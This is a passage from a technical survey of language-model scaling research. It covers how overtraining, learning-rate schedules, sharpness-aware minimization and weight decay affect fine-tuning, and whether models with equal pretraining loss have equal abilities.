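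The flat stretch is informative because this noise test is close to the one Springer and colleagues used. Training on much more text at a constant learning rate did not make the models more sensitive. But Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational and does not prove that the decay caused the extra forgetting. A cooldown experiment like the one on rounding damage would be a more direct test.

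### Pretraining without decay

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compares a constant learning rate with six decaying schedules in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the constant-rate model's difference from the best decaying schedule on each measure, in nats for loss and percentage points for benchmarks. The last row includes *mid-training*, an intermediate stage on higher-quality text.

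| Model | Loss before fine-tuning | Benchmarks before fine-tuning | Benchmarks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2T tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2T tokens, then 500B of mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

Choosing between these models by their performance before fine-tuning would have picked the wrong one every time. A gain of 0.3 points could easily be noise on its own, but the constant learning rate did better in all six settings, including two shorter experiments with mid-training. It was also compared with the best of several alternatives, which is a demanding test. The decaying schedules left the 1-billion-parameter model in regions of the loss landscape two to three times as sharp as those the constant rate reached.

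These experiments show that learning-rate decay can hurt a fine-tuned model when the amount of text is fixed. They do not show whether more text would still do harm at a constant learning rate, which is what Springer and colleagues' claim is about.

Watts, Li, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, also varied the amount of text, training models with 20 to 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens. Some runs used *sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM), which moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favors flat regions of the loss but roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

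When 60-million-parameter models trained on 192 billion tokens were fine-tuned on code, their loss on the original text rose by 0.5 with AdamW and 0.1 with SAM, at the same loss on code. SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining text. Both methods used the same kind of learning-rate schedule, so the harm from longer pretraining depends on more than the learning rate.

SAM models showed less forgetting than AdamW models with the same pretraining loss, so slower learning, which would act like early stopping, does not fully explain SAM's benefit. On three of the five fine-tuning datasets, AdamW models became more fragile as their pretraining loss fell to about 3.43, while SAM models kept improving.

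Changes that required less compute also helped. Higher peak learning rates reduced forgetting even when they made pretraining loss worse. Decaying the learning rate over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but the shortest decay tested, over the last 5%, gave the best trade-off between learning code and forgetting other text. The team also applied SAM to OLMo-2-1B for only 50 billion tokens, after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining. Compared with the standard recipe, this reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31%. It also reduced the damage from rounding the weights to 4 bits by 40%, which supports the idea that the two kinds of fragility have a common cause.

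### Weight decay and learning new tasks

Weight decay during pretraining also affects the results of fine-tuning. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters at several weight decay values and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. At 20 tokens per parameter, the fine-tuned models' reasoning was best with a weight decay of 1.0, ten times the usual setting. Pretraining loss was lowest with a value between 0.5 and 1.0.

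At 140 tokens per parameter, the weight decay that gave the lowest pretraining loss did not give the best results after fine-tuning. A 1-billion-parameter model had a pretraining loss of 2.609 with the usual weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the model trained with 0.3 did best and the one trained with 0.1 did worst.

This does not show that weight decay explains catastrophic overtraining. Han and colleagues measured how well models learned new tasks, and their longest runs had less than a tenth of the data ratio at which OLMo-1B began to decline. Most of the work on sharpness instead measured how much models forgot. Han and colleagues caution that in heavily overtrained models, the benefit of a lower pretraining loss may outweigh that of being easier to adapt.

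### Whether overtraining still pays

A model can become harder to fine-tune and still be the best use of a compute budget. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* considers systems that generate several answers to each question and succeed if any of them is correct. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

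$$1-(1-p)^{k}$$

A model one-tenth the size can make ten attempts with about the same compute as one attempt by the larger model. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model solves a problem 30% of the time and a 7-billion-parameter model solves it 5% of the time. If the smaller model makes ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%.

One paper adds the number of attempts to the Chinchilla law and fits the result to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters. With the compute for both training and answering fixed, the best model is much smaller than Chinchilla recommends and trains on far more tokens per parameter. Newly trained models of this kind outperformed Chinchilla-optimal ones, and the advantage remained after supervised fine-tuning.

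The result applies most clearly to problems whose answers a program can check, since a correct attempt is of little use if nobody can identify it. All the trained models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the recommendations for large budgets are extrapolations. Within those limits, the extra fragility reduces the benefit of longer training but does not eliminate it. The decline that Springer and colleagues measured on OLMo-1B was only 2% to 3%, a small loss for a developer who would otherwise have to run a larger model for every request.

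## Whether pretraining loss can stand in for the separate variables

If N, D, data ratio and depth affected a model only through the pretraining loss it reaches, a researcher who knew that loss could ignore many of the distinctions between them. Developers already work partly this way, since they often choose model sizes, optimizers and data filters by comparing losses.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) claim that models with the same pretraining loss perform equally well on other tasks, whatever their parameter counts and however much text they trained on. They limit the claim to models that share a training corpus, tokenizer and architecture. Lourie and colleagues, whose 2026 work on tuning small models relies on this idea, call it the *perplexity-capability correspondence* and extend it to different architectures.

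If a model's pretraining loss determines its abilities, small-model research is much easier to justify. A researcher comparing two designs only has to show that one reaches any given loss with less compute, and does not have to predict what a large model will be able to do. Lourie and colleagues used this reasoning to compare two placements of the transformer's normalization layers in models with 4 to 134 million parameters. They first checked that both designs followed the same curve of benchmark accuracy against loss, then compared the designs on loss alone. The claim also implies that a small model cannot show an ability that appears only at a loss it cannot reach.

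### Three ways to reach one loss

Two models with equal loss can be very different. By the Chinchilla law with its published constants, each of these models reaches 2.5 nats:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300M | 211B | 705 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| 1B | 36B | 36 | 2.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 5B | 13B | 2.6 | 3.9 × 10²⁰ |

The largest model has 17 times as many parameters as the smallest but trains on a sixteenth as much text, so the two take about the same compute. A 100-million-parameter model would need over 300 trillion tokens to match their loss, and under the refitted constants no amount of text would be enough. If the claim is right, the three models in the table should behave alike.

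### Models of different sizes on one curve

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) tested saved checkpoints of six OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They measured average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks, with two solved examples in each prompt. The accuracy curves for different model sizes largely overlapped when plotted against perplexity, but separated when plotted against compute or training tokens. At a given perplexity, models of different sizes were also improving on much the same tokens.

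Xia and colleagues conclude that models with the same perplexity do not make entirely identical predictions. They generated text by favoring words to which the 125-million-parameter model assigned a higher probability than the 30-billion-parameter model did. The resulting text was grammatical but odd, and larger models assigned it lower probabilities.

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on twelve tasks. On each task, the three sizes followed the same curve of performance against loss. Because checkpoints with equal loss came from different stages of training, the team also trained 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters on 33 to 500 billion tokens, each with its own learning-rate schedule. The finished models again followed shared curves, but on four of the twelve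 tasks all 28 scored close to random guessing. This better-controlled experiment therefore supports a shared relationship between loss and performance on only eight tasks.

Other measures of behaviour show a similar pattern. When Oh and Schuler plotted fit to human reading times against perplexity, models of all sizes also fell on one curve. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined over 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All the models went through similar phases, in which their predictions came to resemble the statistics of longer and longer word sequences. This shows that the models learn in a common order, but not that they behave identically at equal loss.

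For overtrained models, the main evidence comes from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three web datasets, at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. Within each dataset, the average error on 17 tasks roughly followed

$$\text{error} = u - v\,e^{-wL}$$

where L is the loss and u, v and w are fitted constants. From runs that took a twentieth of the compute, they predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter to within 0.05% of its value. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model at 640 tokens per parameter, the prediction was off by 3.6%. The first figure owes something to luck or to the choice of runs, because leaving one model out of the fit raised that error to 10.6%. Still, the same curve worked for compute-optimal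 and heavily overtrained models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reports a similar result for several ways of expanding the training data: *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that runs of every kind and size fell on one curve of benchmark performance against validation loss.

### Loss thresholds that look like size thresholds

The four tasks on which Du and colleagues' smaller models were guessing were two sets of exam questions and two sets of math word problems. The three large models also guessed at random until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then improved steadily. Scoring answers as right or wrong can make gradual progress look sudden, so the team also measured the probability the models gave to the correct choice on the exams. That probability began to rise at the same loss. Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent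 if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

In a suite of models trained on the same amount of text, a loss threshold looks like a size threshold. If an ability appears below a loss of η, the Chinchilla law gives the smallest model that shows it:

$$N = \left(\frac{A}{\eta - E - B/D^{\beta}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Suppose η is 2.2. This is only an illustration, because the losses of models trained on different corpora are not comparable. The ability would appear at about 2.5 billion parameters in a suite trained on 300 billion tokens, and at about 0.8 billion parameters in a suite trained on 3 trillion tokens. Someone with only the first suite might report that the ability requires 2.5 billion parameters.

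The threshold may be less sharp than it looks. Xia and colleagues examined tasks on which the largest finished models seemed to jump ahead. Accuracy on these tasks rose smoothly during training, mostly after perplexity had fallen below 8 (a loss of 2.1 nats).

### The effect of the training text

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, investigated why the condition of shared training text matters. Using over 6,000 checkpoints, they fitted a *loss-to-loss* law, which relates a model's loss on one kind of text to its loss on another:

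$$L_y = K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

Here L_x is the loss on general text, L_y is the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, and E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that a model trained on a given corpus could reach on each of the two. The team then changed one part of the training setup at a time to see whether the curve moved.

Changing the pretraining text moved it a lot. Changing the number or width of the layers, the context length or the learning rate hardly moved it. Even replacing the transformer (a Llama model) with Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention, had a limited effect. These models have about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens:

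| Pretraining text | Loss on that text, Mamba | Loss on that text, Llama | Average loss on five benchmarks, Mamba | Average loss on five benchmarks, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 2.90 | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | 2.75 | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

The choice of text changes the benchmark loss by up to 0.9 nats, and the choice of architecture changes it by at most 0.16. But the 0.16 figure is an average, and the difference can be larger on a single benchmark. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, the two FineWeb-Edu models differ by 0.46 nats, although their losses on the training text agree to two decimal places.

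The finding on optimizer settings covers only two learning rates, two schedules and two weight decay values, all with AdamW. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also trained their own models on no more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. They mention work by Saunshi and colleagues in which gradually increasing a network's depth during training did change how perplexity translated into accuracy.

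Loss comparisons can also fail within one model's training if the text changes partway through. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a second training stage, on a different mixture, in which models with lower training loss scored worse on benchmarks. The report says the likely reason is that the new mixture differed from the benchmark text.

### Single tasks

Averaging over many tasks hides a lot of variation. Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error of their 6.9-billion-parameter models to within 3% on every training set, but their predictions for individual tasks were off by 2% to 82%.

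*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined all 46 tasks from the study by Gadre and colleagues, who had selected 17 that a small model could do clearly better than chance. Performance on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

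This result counts against forecasting from loss more than against the claim that models with equal loss perform alike. Accuracy on a task could jump at a loss of 2.2 and still be the same for every model with that loss. Lourie and colleagues note that models with equal loss do tend to perform alike. But a researcher with small models usually wants to know how accuracy will change at lower losses, and for most of these tasks a curve fitted at higher losses would not predict this.

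How models compare at equal loss also depends on the text used to measure that loss. On a conversational question-answering task, models trained on RedPajama seemed better than models trained on C4 when both had the same loss on C4, but worse when both had the same loss on program code.

### Equal averages, unequal skills

Pretraining loss is an average over all the validation text, so models with the same average can differ on parts of it. If code makes up a tenth of the text, a model that is 0.18 nats better than another on code and 0.02 nats worse on everything else has the same loss.

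Differences like this could come from how developers divide their compute between parameters and training data. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets and tested them on 19 datasets. At a fixed budget, the best model for knowledge questions had more parameters than the model with the lowest overall validation loss. The best model for code was smaller and trained on more text. Increasing the share of code in the training data reduced the difference, but the best model for knowledge was still larger than the best model for code when each skill had the same share of relevant text.

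This evidence suggests that the 5-billion-parameter model in the first table should know more facts and the 300-million-parameter model should be better at code, even though they have the same loss and compute. Roberts and colleagues compared models at equal compute, not equal loss, so this is an inference. Du and colleagues, who did not test code, found that models of different sizes did equally well on trivia questions at the same loss, so the difference in knowledge may be small.

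Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found a clearer exception in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained mixture-of-experts models on 125 billion tokens each, varying the width, the number of experts per layer (8 to 256) and the number that process each token (2 to 16). Accuracy on trivia questions and a commonsense test followed the pretraining loss regardless of these choices, but accuracy on math word problems did not. Adding experts kept lowering the pretraining loss but, past a certain point, made the math results worse. Among models with the same loss, those that used more experts per token were better at math. Reinforcement learning and extra compute at answering time did not change this pattern. Looped models, which reasoned better than expected from their perplexity, also use more computation per token for their parameter count.

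Repeated data creates another exception, because the validation loss falls and then rises, so an early checkpoint and a late one can have the same loss but different accuracy. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that autoregressive models kept improving on benchmarks after their validation loss had started to rise. This is possible because choosing the right answer depends on how likely it is compared with the wrong ones. If the loss on the right answer rises by 0.1 nats and the loss on the wrong answers rises by 0.3, the model predicts the text less well but is more likely to choose the right answer.

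### Equal predictions from different weights

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, looked for differences between models whose loss had nearly reached its minimum. They used artificial text from three generators, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Their models, most of them transformers with 2 to 730 million parameters, learned to fill in missing words. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's hidden states for a new task.

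Among models with almost the same pretraining loss, larger ones gave better classifiers, by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% on the three kinds of text. Training for longer after the loss had leveled off also helped. Adding a training objective that made the hidden states less useful lowered accuracy with almost no change in loss. A 235-million-parameter model trained normally had a loss of 3.204 and a classification accuracy of 49.2%, while one trained with the extra objective had a loss of 3.206 and an accuracy of 42.3%.

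Liu and colleagues explain this by the flatness of the loss around the solution. Even at the minimum loss, random differences between batches keep moving the weights, and they proved that under certain assumptions this movement leads towards flatter regions. A larger network can reproduce a smaller one, for instance by setting its extra weights to zero, so its flattest solution should be at least as flat as the smaller network's. In their experiments, flatter models gave better classifiers.

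The conflict with Du and colleagues is smaller than the titles suggest. Models at the lowest possible loss must all give the same probabilities on text from the generator. They can differ only in how they compute those probabilities, which matters when someone trains a classifier on the hidden states or fine-tunes the weights. Du and colleagues prompted their models without changing the weights. They also point out that large language models are usually far from their minimum loss.

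A model's loss measures how well it predicts with its current weights, and is a poor guide to what happens when those weights change. Models with similar losses lost different amounts of accuracy after their weights were rounded, and models trained with sharpness-aware minimization forgot less after fine-tuning than AdamW models with the same loss. By Kumar and colleagues' formula, rounding would do about 11 times as much damage to the 300-million-parameter model in the first table as to the 5-billion-parameter one. Later work on learning-rate schedules casts doubt on that number, but equal loss is still no reason to expect equal damage. Loss also doesn't fully capture the effect of depth, since Petty and colleagues' deeper models generalized better than shallower ones with the same pretraining loss.

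The claim that pretraining loss can stand in for the separate variables therefore holds best for average performance on prompted tasks, among models that share their training text and use similar computation per token. It is less reliable for single skills, and there is good evidence against it for compression and further training.

### Comparing models at matched loss

A matched-loss comparison needs one validation text for all the models. If their tokenizers differ, the loss per token is misleading, because a longer token contains more text to predict. Measuring loss per byte of text avoids this:

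$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes per token}}$$

A loss of 2.5 nats is 0.90 bits per byte if the average token has 4 bytes, but 0.80 if it has 4.5.

Using saved checkpoints takes the least compute when looking for models with equal loss, but a large model reaches a given loss early, at a high learning rate, while a small one may reach it near the end of its learning-rate decay. This difference seems to matter little for average accuracy, since Du and colleagues found shared curves with both checkpoints and finished models. It matters much more for rounding and fine-tuning, which depend on the schedule. For those, each model needs its own run that ends at the target loss.

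Matching the loss also requires training the small model on more text. If the 300-million-parameter and 5-billion-parameter models behave differently, the cause could be the number of parameters, the amount of text, the data ratio or the number of steps. If they behave alike, the effects of model size and amount of text may have canceled out.

A third model, with 300 million parameters and 13 billion training tokens, helps to separate these possibilities. It has the same size as one of the first two models and the same training text as the other, and its predicted loss is 2.8. If behaviour depends mainly on size, it should resemble the other 300-million-parameter model despite its higher loss. To test whether loss is sufficient, a researcher can instead keep N and D fixed and change the training method until two models reach the same loss. Any reliable difference in their behaviour shows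 that loss alone does not determine it.

Researchers interested in one skill can compare models at equal performance on that skill instead of equal loss. Because loss averages over the whole corpus, *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares two 8-billion-parameter designs by how many tokens each needs to reach the same accuracy on MMLU. The standard design reached its final score after a trillion tokens, and the new design matched that score with about 30% fewer.
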